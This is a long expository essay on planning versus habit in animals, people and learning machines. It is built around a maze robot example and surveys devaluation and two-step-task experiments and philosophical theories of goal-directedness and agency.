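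Planning supplies some counterexamples to the bold claim. A robot whose only goal is to reach room B can search backward from room B, tracing the corridor to the junction without ever considering room A. Daw mentions this kind of backward search, but adds that it usually isn't available when many outcomes carry rewards, because there is no single place to start from. Ordinary forward search still fits Campbell's description well. Rats may fit it too, since they sometimes look back and forth at a junction as though considering one path after the other. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this "vicarious trial and error".

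The philosopher Karl Popper gave the idea its best-known wording when he said that our theories can "die in our stead". Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the phrase to a lecture Popper gave in Cambridge in 1977. An animal that tests a bad idea by acting on it may be killed, whereas people can state the idea, find the mistake in it and drop it.

### Dennett's tower and its critics

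In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) arranges four kinds of creatures as floors of what he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor, and natural selection tests their designs by letting them live or die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also try out different actions during their lives and repeat those that bring rewards. Popperian creatures reject the worst actions before trying any. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, think with tools that others have made, especially words. The Q-learning robot is Skinnerian and the planning robot is Popperian.

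Dennett's Popperian creature tests actions in its head before taking them, so its feedback has to come from an "inner environment" that tends to favour the actions the real world would reward. This inner environment must contain a great deal of information about the world, but it can't be a copy of it. It can represent a hot stove without being hot. Craik made the same point with the tide predictor, a machine that calculates tides without looking like the sea.

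Godfrey-Smith finds several faults in the tower, including a missing floor. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Such an animal can learn useful facts without registering whether its own actions turn out well or badly. Godfrey-Smith calls these animals Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, and thinks they probably evolved before Skinnerian ones. They include a nematode worm with 302 neurons. This kind of learning doesn't work by producing variations and keeping the successful ones, so it also counts against Campbell's bold claim. A robot that plans could learn much of its transition model in the same way, by noting what follows what, whether or not the result is good.

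Another objection is that no single step comes next above the Skinnerian floor. Some animals learn abstract rules, some copy others, some form mental maps, and some may understand causes, and an animal can have one of these abilities without the others. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new sizes, but that doesn't show that they understand causes.

Understanding causes may matter most for planning. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to expect fruit on windy days, yet never realise that it could shake the branch itself. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment of this kind by Alex Taylor's group, with a puzzle box that sometimes gave food. Two-year-old children used what they had seen happen to work out a new way to get the reward, but New Caledonian crows didn't. A planner needs to predict the results of its own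 actions, including some it has never taken, and a record of what tends to happen together may not be enough for that.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett lets too many animals into the Popperian class. In some of his writings, Dennett counts any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter the actions it tries, which would include fish. But classical conditioning already provides a filter of that kind. Trial and error has moved inside the animal only if something in the animal assesses the consequences of each option. People can do this, and some other mammals and birds might be able to, but Godfrey-Smith considers it unclear whether any other animal can.

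That stricter requirement is better here because it matches the difference between the two robots. Cached values of 0.9 for left and 0.54 for right also filter actions, but without assessing where they lead. Dennett's *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) allows for such cases. He calls the four creatures deliberate caricatures and describes some that fall between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. He suggests that in a rudimentary Popperian creature, each option arouses an immediate good or bad feeling, and these feelings determine how the options are ranked. His extreme case is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that has been ill once after eating something avoids that taste from then on. Dennett describes this as a less demanding substitute for a model that understands more, and says it is easy to trick.

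### Selection, control and where the search takes place

In AI safety research, *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a similar distinction between two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can produce any candidate, get feedback on it and go on to another, and only its final output matters. A typical example is a program that tries many settings for a neural network and returns the best. A control process gets only one path through the world, so each step matters. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't go back and try a different course.

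At the junction, both robots are controllers, since each makes a turn and must accept the result. Only the planner has a selection process inside it. Demski describes chess programs in the same way, because they must play each game well but examine many moves before making one. Demski also says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful one. The search finds what is best according to the model, but whether the controller succeeds depends on the real world.

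Missiles may not fit either description of the robots. Demski suggests that a missile could track its target with a simple world model and then compute its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A commenter on the post gives a clearer example, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve by solving an equation. The program works out in advance what is best without trying any point on the curve. This is true even if people found the equation by trial and error, as a defender of Campbell could argue, because the program itself runs no trials when it solves the equation.

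Demski is still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control, and considers whether they might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. Natural selection is hard to classify because it compares many candidates, as a selection process does, but has no model to test them in, so the animals that fail die.

A system can search for the best option in the world itself or in a map of it. A driver can find the quicker of two routes by driving both or by adding up the times marked on a map. The procedure is the same either way. Natural selection and the Q-learner search in the world, and the planner searches in the map. The advantage of searching in the world is that there is no map to make or get wrong. Someone has to make a map first, and it helps only with questions about things they included. But they can draw it before anyone knows the destination,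 and it can then be used for many different journeys.

So planning can be trial and error and still differ from what the Q-learner does. The planner uses computing time to try actions in its model, whereas the Q-learner has to walk to room A and may get a stomach ache from the food. The planner can also try actions it has never taken, if its model covers them. Unlike the Q-learner, it stores its knowledge of the corridors separately from its knowledge of the foods, so everything it learned about the route to room A while the food was good remains useful after the food has spoiled.

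## Experiments that separate habit from foresight

Before the food in room A spoiled, an observer could not distinguish the Q-learning robot from the planning robot by counting successes, and psychologists had the same difficulty with rats. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, everyone agreed that rats got through a maze faster and with fewer errors as they gained experience, but they disagreed sharply about why. Stimulus-response theorists held that practice strengthened the links between what a rat sensed and what it did, as if its brain were a telephone switchboard, while Edward Tolman argued that the rat was learning a map of the maze.

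Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, recommend studying the characteristic ways behaviour goes wrong, since many methods lead to good behaviour. A sudden change in the task reveals these errors, because cached values take longer to correct than a model.

### Latent learning

Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) made such a change by adding food to a maze that some rats already knew. Each rat ran the maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never found any, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that by day 12, after finding food only once, the third group was doing as well as the rats that had found it every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without any reward, and used it once they had a reason to.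 Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

A Q-learner whose entries all started at 0 would have learned nothing in the first ten days, because every reward and every estimate would have been 0. The meal on day 11 would then have raised only the entry for the last step, so the robot's choices at all the earlier junctions would have been no better on day 12. Monte Carlo control would have done better, because it credits every turn that led to the food. But the rats that found food from the start improved only gradually, and they would have mastered the maze by day 2 if one meal were enough to teach a rat the whole route in this way.

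Food may not have been the only reward, however. If the rats wanted to get out of the maze, and reaching the goal box got them out, they could have built cached values for the right turns without food. That might explain some of the hidden learning, but it doesn't explain well why performance jumped after one meal.

### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) made the opposite change. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Then, away from the lever, they used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. When the rats went back to the lever, those made ill after the earned food pressed it significantly less than those made ill after the free food.

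Both groups had been ill, and both had turned against a food they used to eat near the lever, so feeling unwell or disliking the place can't explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever produced, and they used that knowledge even though pressing had never gone badly for them. The planning robot did the same after the news about room A.

The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat that pressed out of habit would have got food it disliked and begun to press less, as the Q-learner did after three bad runs, and the experimenters would have been measuring new learning. Without food, the rats could rely only on what they had already learned. But the lack of food also discourages pressing, so experimenters have to compare these rats with others that take the same unrewarded test without the devaluation, as Daw, Niv and Dayan point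 out.

Adams (1982) then varied the amount of practice. Some rats earned food with 100 presses before the devaluation, and others with 500. The rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less if the food had been paired with illness, but those with 500 pressed just as much whether or not it had. Many psychologists define a habit as an action that continues, as it did in the second group, after its outcome has lost its value.

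Neither robot could produce both of Adams's results. The planning robot would respond to the news however much practice it had had, and the Q-learner would ignore it even after very little practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan therefore suggest that a rat has both mechanisms and acts on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Early in training, searching a rough model gives a less uncertain estimate than cached values based on a few trials. With practice, the cached values become reliable and the rat acts on them instead.

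Their theory also fits a stranger result. To get a pellet, a rat usually has to press the lever and then push open a flap. In some experiments, well-practiced rats kept pressing the lever for a devalued pellet but stopped pushing the flap to get it. The flap is closer to the food, so a search from there is shorter and less likely to go wrong.

Extra practice doesn't always lead to a habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan note that rats trained with several actions and several foods can stay sensitive to devaluation for much longer. The two-room maze has two turns and two foods, so a rat might turn right even after hundreds of runs. Some actions also change after devaluation only if the rat has tasted the food again since its illness. Otherwise, the rat may keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that it dislikes the food.

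### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action goal-directed. The animal must be sensitive to whether the action causes the outcome, and to what the outcome is worth to it now. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* why the devaluation test needs both. A change in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the animal knows that pressing produces that food and considers how much it values the food now when deciding whether to press.

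An experimenter can separately test whether the rat is sensitive to what its actions cause. Suppose pellets begin to arrive just as often when the rat leaves the lever alone as when it presses. The food is as good as ever, and a pellet still follows many presses, but pressing no longer gains the rat anything. A rat with this sensitivity should press less.

Failing the devaluation test doesn't show which condition is missing. A rat that keeps pressing the lever might know exactly what it delivers and press anyway, or might never have learned which food came from it. Passing doesn't show that the rat searched a full world model, either. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor representation, which can adjust to new rewards without such a search by using stored predictions of which situations will follow.

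### The two-step task

Devaluation normally happens once in an experiment, so each subject provides only one informative moment. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task for people in which the value of the outcomes keeps changing. Seventeen people completed 201 trials each. On each trial, they first chose between two Tibetan characters, whose meaning was irrelevant. Each character led to its usual coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. The screen then offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money that drifted slowly throughout the experiment.

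The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that the left character usually leads to a blue screen and the right one to a pink screen. A player chooses left, lands on pink, and wins. A learner that repeats rewarded choices becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner instead raises its estimate of pink's value and becomes more likely to choose right, since that usually leads to pink.

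Suppose that the best option on the blue screen is worth 0.5, and that the win raises the planner's estimate for pink from 0.4 to 0.6. Before the trial, left was worth $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.47$ and right was worth 0.43. Afterwards the values are

$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53 \qquad \text{right: } 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57$$

The planner switches to right, even though left has just led to a win. The table shows how each kind of system should respond to the four possible trials.

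| Last trial | Learner that repeats what paid | Planner with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | more likely to repeat the first choice | more likely to repeat it |
| Usual screen, no win | less likely | less likely |
| Rare screen, win | more likely | less likely |
| Rare screen, no win | less likely | more likely |

The players' choices combined the patterns in the two columns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for the learner, but the size of the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as it would for the planner. Daw, Gershman and colleagues fitted a formula that mixed cached values with values from a search. The median player's mix was 61% cached and 39% planned, with large differences between people. Players also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had won.

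The experimenters also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region closely associated with dopamine, reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each player's choices. The experimenters had expected it to follow the prediction errors of a purely model-free learner. Daw, Gershman and colleagues took the result as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the theory of two competing controllers that Daw, Niv and Dayan had proposed six years earlier.

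### Planning with a mistaken model

The mixture may partly be an illusion, because the table assumes that planners have the right model of the task. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that many players have the wrong model.

The player who landed on pink might think the characters have swapped their usual screens. This player would then expect left to lead to pink 70% of the time, making left worth 0.57 and right 0.53. The player would plan correctly from this belief and choose left again, but the analysis would count the choice as evidence of trial-and-error learning.

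Feher da Silva and Hare came across the problem by accident. A blog post on their work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, describes an earlier experiment on habits in which winning seemed to have a negative effect that neither mechanism could explain. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages in the instructions with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. A poster with almost the same title (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) describes a "magic carpet" version with 21 participants and a "spaceship" version with 24. Both stories gave a reason for the rare transitions.

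With these instructions, people made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. This result alone doesn't prove that players in older studies were planning badly, because they may have relied on cached values and the clearer explanation may have made planning easier. But the researchers also found that simulated pure planners with mistaken models looked like a mixture of the two mechanisms, and they found evidence of misunderstandings among real players. We therefore can't assume that the 61% figure is the share of trial and error in human choice.

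Model-free learning can also be mistaken for planning. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), the same researchers showed that small changes to the design can make purely model-free programs produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning. Psychologists still use such tasks, for example to test whether people can learn which strategy suits their environment (Held, Lesage and colleagues, *When models matter*, 2025).

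### Failed attempts to create habits in people

Adams's experiment can be adapted for people by having one group practise much more than another and then making an outcome worthless. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence, only one study had found that extra practice made people less sensitive to this loss of value. In that study, by Elizabeth Tricomi's group (2009), 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

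Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried to produce this effect in five experiments and failed every time. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. A square on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which students could prevent by pressing the left pedal in time. The right side worked the same way. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the machine, told the students that it would receive no more shocks, and gave them nine more trials. The machine gave no shocks during this test, although the students still expected them on the other wrist. If practice creates habits, the group with 99 trials should have pressed the pedal for the disconnected wrist more often than the other group, but it didn't. Neither did the better-practised group in a version with loud noises. Another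 task gave the same result, as did two attempts to repeat the Tricomi experiment.

Each group in these experiments had at least 24 people, compared with 15 or 16 in the original study, so small samples don't obviously explain the failures. But the failures don't show that people have no habits. Ninety-nine trials is little practice compared with years of driving home to the same address. Telling students that a shock can't come may also prompt them to think about what they are doing, which would undermine a test of habit.

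Some apparent successes are also doubtful. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examines a test that had seemed to reveal habits in people, and reports that the participants knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have controlled their behaviour.

### Habits from repetition

All of this leaves room for a different idea of what a habit is. The neuroscientist Kevin Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed that habits come from repetition alone, without any cached values. In their theory, the strength $H$ of a habit changes each time the animal acts:

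$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_H\,\big(c - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the alternatives, and $\alpha_H$ sets how fast habits form. If $\alpha_H$ is 0.1, ten left turns in the two-room maze raise the strength of turning left from 0 to 0.65, and thirty raise it to 0.96. Reward doesn't appear in the rule, so these values would be the same even if room A had always been empty. Food affects the habit only indirectly, by leading a separate goal-directed mechanism to choose left often enough for the habit to form.

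This is close to Thorndike's law of exercise, and its prediction for what happens after the food spoils differs from Q-learning's. The Q-learning robot stops going left after three bad runs. A robot that acted on repetition alone would never stop, because each bad run would strengthen its habit. The habit would fade only after a goal-directed mechanism had sent the robot right, perhaps many times.

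The unrewarded devaluation test can't separate these two kinds of robot, since both would keep turning left. Letting them find the spoiled food could separate them, but the standard test avoids this. Evidence from the two-step task weakly favours repetition, because players tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had been rewarded, though other kinds of inertia could also explain that. If Miller and colleagues are right, the model-free part of a player's choices is also a poor measure of habit, because it reflects the effect of reward.

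### A devaluation test for machines

Most of these difficulties come from having to infer an animal's mechanism from its behavior. With a machine, the experimenter can copy the subject exactly and interfere with its internal workings. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to run the devaluation test on an artificial agent.

In an experiment by Claire Gillan's group, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless more often than healthy people did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Strong habits could explain their behaviour, but so could this weaker knowledge. De Wit and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because they couldn't produce stronger habits through practice.

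For the machine version, the experimenter trains an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent. Finally, both copies take the test without feedback. Suppose that an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from the two explanations:

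| Test | If habits are too strong | If knowledge of outcomes is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two copies | only the long-trained copy persists | both copies persist to a similar degree |
| Ask which response earned which outcome | the agent knows | the agent knows less |
| Switch off the pathway from cue to response | the agent adjusts to the new value | the agent still persists |

The last test is the most informative, but it requires an agent whose habit pathway the experimenter can distinguish from the rest. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence because there are many ways to solve such a simple task. For example, the table-based Q-learner would match the right-hand column on the first two tests, because it would persist after both short and long training and has no record of which outcome its actions earned. It would persist because it has only cached values and no goal-directed mechanism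 that could fail.

How the experimenter devalues the outcome also matters. Telling an agent that the food is spoiled changes its input, so a stored reaction to the news alone could make it switch. Devaluing the food without telling the agent is a stricter test, provided the agent has a chance to discover the new value away from the cues it trained on.

Results from this kind of experiment are harder to interpret for language models than for rats, because the models' training text includes descriptions of similar experiments. Textbooks describe how people with habits keep responding for worthless outcomes after long training. A language model could produce the same pattern by continuing text like that in its training data, without having formed a habit of its own. It could also stop responding because a sensible person in the text would.

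Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is for experiments that try to change an agent by having it read text. The experimenter can ask language models from other developers to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If the models predict it correctly, the result doesn't show whether the agent really changed or only continued familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read traumatic stories and fell after it read relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes.

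When training has changed an agent's internal connections, the experimenter can compare the trained agent with a "told copy", which is the agent as it was before training, given a description of the training history in words. If the two behave alike, reading about the training is enough to produce the behaviour. If they don't, the training probably added something, as long as the told copy has shown on another task that it can use such a description. Switching off a pathway is a more direct test, because the text the agent reads stays the same.

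Schulz and Scheuber propose this devaluation test but report no results from it. They mention that GPT-3, an early large language model, showed signs of planning with a model of the task in a choice experiment presented as text. This is weak evidence of foresight, since GPT-3 may have drawn on descriptions of similar experiments.

Researchers have also built habits into agents deliberately. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated people a selection from a list of 571 everyday habits, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A language model predicts where possible actions would lead and scores how well they serve the current goal. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of goal value and habit strength, a rule inspired by the theory of Miller and colleagues. Stress gives habits more weight.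 Suppose a habit has a strength of 0.9 but a goal value of only 0.2, while a new action has a goal value of 0.9 and no habit strength. With a weight of 0.6 on goals and 0.4 on habits, the new action scores 0.54 and the habit 0.48, so the agent takes the new action. If stress halves the weight on goals to 0.3 and raises the weight on habits to 0.7, the habit scores 0.69 and the new action 0.27, so the agent follows the habit.

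Such an agent might well fail a devaluation test under stress, but only because its designers chose those weights. Agents that learn by trial and error and have never read any text are better subjects. They have no account of the experiment to imitate, so any habit or foresight they show must come from their training or design. The result is known in advance for a Q-learner with a table, but a large neural network trained in the same way could show either habit or foresight.

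## What makes a system goal-directed

By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the Q-learning robot's left turn was not goal-directed even before the food spoiled, because the turn did not depend on the food's current value. The criteria may seem too strict. If the robot trains with the same rule in a larger maze, starting from many different places, it will learn to find the food from any of them. If someone then moves the robot to another corridor, it will head for the food again. Many engineers would say that this robot has a goal.

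Psychologists use "goal-directed" to separate two kinds of action in the same animal. Philosophers and computer scientists more often want to know what separates rats and homing missiles from falling stones. They have looked for the difference in a system's behavior, its internal states, its history, and how well people can predict it by assuming that it has a goal.

### Behaviour that corrects its own errors

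Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only an object's behaviour, not its internal workings. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admitted that this definition was vague, and they relied on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move towards any final condition, while a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own.

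A homing torpedo works by negative feedback. The gap between its present state and its goal controls its steering, so a drift to the left produces a correction to the right. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed reserving the word "teleological", which means concerned with ends, for behaviour under this kind of control. Their account is attractive because it explains how both machines and animals can pursue goals by responding to a present error, without requiring a future event to cause a present one.

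Some feedback systems also predict. An amoeba only follows the source it responds to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Prediction alone is not planning, because the cat can predict the mouse's path without comparing several actions it might take.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel built a fuller theory on two properties, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines both without mentioning goals. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise stop it from reaching the outcome. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The Q-learner in the larger maze has both properties, at least in the places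 where it has trained.

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there if someone pushes it, so it counts as goal-directed if that is all goal-directedness requires. Nagel tried to exclude such cases with a further condition, which Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds somewhat obscure. Another reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees and the marble has very little of it, since it can recover from only one kind of disturbance.

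Cases where a system fails to reach its goal are harder to explain. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but it doesn't reach that outcome by any route. We can't simply say that it would have chased a mouse if one had appeared because, as Tugby points out, the owner might have put down some salmon at the same moment, and the cat might have gone for that instead. The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, even though it wasn't waiting for cream. Adding "unless something interferes" doesn't help much. If interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is trivial, because the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it from doing so whatever its goal was.

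With a robot, we can at least run the missing trials. Suppose we swap the foods in the two-room maze while both are still good. The Q-learner keeps turning left for some runs, then switches to turning right. The goal we infer from its behaviour therefore depends on how long we watch. Over a few runs it seems to aim to turn left, and over many runs it seems to aim to get the better food.

### An inner state that represents the end

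We could instead look for the cat's goal inside the cat. In *Teleology* (1976), the philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that to act for an end is to act because of a desire for it and a belief about how to get it. As Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) explain in a review of the book, "Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu" means, roughly, that Peter took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed that the antibiotic would help. In the full version, this desire and belief start and sustain a desire to take the antibiotic. Once Peter also believes that the moment is right, these states produce an internal state that controls the action.

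This allows for failure, since Peter has the same goal whether or not the antibiotic works. It also separates having a goal from doing something useful. Woodfield imagined a calf with a genetic defect that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail. This does the calf no good, but it is still what the calf is trying to do.

Woodfield argued that internal states sufficiently like desires and beliefs can produce goal-directed behaviour, even in systems without minds. Nagel objected that this doesn't cover all the cases biologists care about. A tadpole develops reliably into a frog, for example, but nothing in its genes is much like a desire to be one. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis but think it needs to go further, because belief and desire may be as puzzling as the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

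Okasha suggests a less demanding version, in which the inner representation needn't be conscious. A system could have an internal state that represents the goal, compare it with the actual situation, and act to change the situation. Some animal behaviour works this way, though it is unclear whether growth and other bodily processes do. If they don't, Okasha thinks we should conclude that the processes people call goal-directed share no single nature. They may have in common only that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

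Examining a system's internal workings can also correct a false impression that it plans. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to study the route before they set off. According to Okasha, experiments show that they use a simple rule, choosing their direction at each moment by whether they can see horizontal lines. This rule happens to suit the spider's surroundings, so the behaviour it produces looks like planning.

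On Woodfield's view, the planning robot plausibly has a goal. Its list of foods functions partly as a desire and its map functions as a belief, and together they make it turn right after the news. The Q-learner's cached values don't represent any outcome, so at most it has something like a liking for turning left. Woodfield's view therefore gives the same result as the devaluation test.

However, a system may not need to represent the goal itself. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a finding by Mohamady El-Gaby's group that mice encode how far they have progressed through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This counts against a theory that requires an explicit representation of the goal, but less against one like Okasha's, because a record of progress also represents where the animal is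 in relation to the goal.

### Dretske and the right kind of history

A third group of philosophers explains goals by past effects. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that, roughly, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Similarly, a trained robot turns left because left turns have led to food. On this view, a goal requires neither a mind nor any influence from the future, because the effects of earlier actions of the same type explain the current one.

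As it stands, the formula includes too much. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Wright also recognised that functions and goals can differ. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day, and experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the light around them constant. Wright took the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the benefit is probably avoiding predators. On either view, the plankton track light, but the behaviour evolved for another reason.

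Fred Dretske's theory concerns learning within a single life. Butlin sets out its three conditions for a type of output to be an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that pecks at various things may find that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because of the correlation. For Dretske, the state now amounts to a belief that a red pellet is ahead, and this belief causes the pecking.

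A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. On Dretske's theory, its output isn't an action, because engineers connected that state to the heating. Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made the connection. Butlin agrees that there is more to say about this, but accepts Dretske's point and objects instead that the theory counts some systems as agents when they clearly aren't.

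### Butlin's instrumental view

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which a system produces an output for each example and then receives the correct one. During training, a certain pattern of activity inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions. Butlin nevertheless holds that it is no more an agent than a heart is, because it has the function of classifying images but doesn't pursue a goal.

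Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways. The feedback is a reward and a new situation, not the correct action. The system's actions also affect what it encounters next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture follows. To do well, a reinforcement learner has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward later. Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning, and this process is sensitive to instrumental value. Being sensitive to instrumental value means that information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and that the process serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

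A system can be goal-directed without a world model. Q-learning and Monte Carlo control both produce goal-directed agents because they credit an action with rewards that come later. R-max also qualifies, because it learns a world model and then uses it to look several steps ahead.

Butlin then applies the view to some less obvious cases:

- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent. Its choices earn rewards but don't change the situation it faces next, so it has no later advantage to learn about.
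- A planner that receives its model from a programmer is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. It has little independence from what its designers knew.
- A reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of its behaviour. If engineers then freeze it, so that it can't learn any more, it is still an agent, because the same history still explains what it does.
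- A network that learns by supervised learning to copy an agent's choices is not an agent, even if it behaves in exactly the same way.

In the last case, the copy also turns left because this leads to food, in the sense that this is why the original turns left. But its training only compared its answers with the original's, so it would have learned equally well from a list of arbitrary turns. The fact that turning left leads to food affected which answers the original gave, but not how the copy learned from them.

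History matters on this view because it provides a standard of success. Training keeps the features of AlexNet that help it give correct labels, so helping it do that is their function. We can also explain a reinforcement learner's individual actions by how actions of that kind have contributed to reward over a whole run. Butlin says the whole system has the goal because the whole system carries out the run.

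One objection to all such theories concerns "swampman", an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman talks and acts just as the person would, but these theories imply that it isn't an agent at first, because it has no history of learning. Butlin accepts this consequence.

Copying a computer program raises a more realistic problem for Butlin's distinction. If engineers copy a frozen learner's connection strengths to a second robot, that robot is presumably an agent, since the learner's history also explains its behaviour. If they instead train a new network on a complete record of the learner's choices, the result is not an agent. Yet both procedures transfer the learner's policy to a new machine, and neither is sensitive to what the policy achieves. A defence of the distinction would need to explain why it matters so much whether engineers copy the connection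 strengths or the choices.

It also seems odd to deny that the planner is an agent because someone else drew its map. In the maze, it is the robot that can turn right on the first run after the news, as could a person who had learned the layout from a map. Butlin considers instead defining action by the reasoning that takes place at the moment of choice, but objects that this would put AlexNet and DQN, the Atari-playing program, in the same class, since neither reasons much before it responds. That objection has little force for anyone content to say that neither has goals. Butlin's planner would also need only a small change to become an agent. If the robot corrected its map after each run, it would be learning, and using what it learned to choose actions for their later effects.

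Butlin's account of goals is compatible with the psychologists' view because, as the paper states, it is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. A Q-learner can therefore be an agent whose every action is a habit. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), distinguishes several forms of agency. Reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and those that search forward through a model can also do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This distinction separates the two robots. If the planning robot has learned its map, it can turn right for the reason that the corridor leads to good food, whereas the Q-learner's table contains no such reason.

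### Intent without planning

Ashton and Franklin go further and argue that a system that only looks up its actions, such as a Q-learner, can have intentions. Their motive is practical, because the law defines some wrongs, including many kinds of deception, partly by intent. If programs that do not plan could not intend anything, those laws would not apply to them.

Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in which a person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't explicitly require planning. A reinforcement learner has a reward function, which could stand in for wanting. During training, the learner became more likely to choose actions that made a rewarded outcome more likely, which could stand in for acting on a belief.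 Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch the word "belief", since the learner can't predict what its action will do.

Duff also offers a test that suits the robot better. People intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for something like disappointment in learners that store values. The Q-learner's negative temporal difference error on finding the spoiled food would qualify, so by this test it was trying to get something. But there would have been no error if the food had been replaced with another kind worth 1, so the error doesn't show that the robot was trying to get that particular food.

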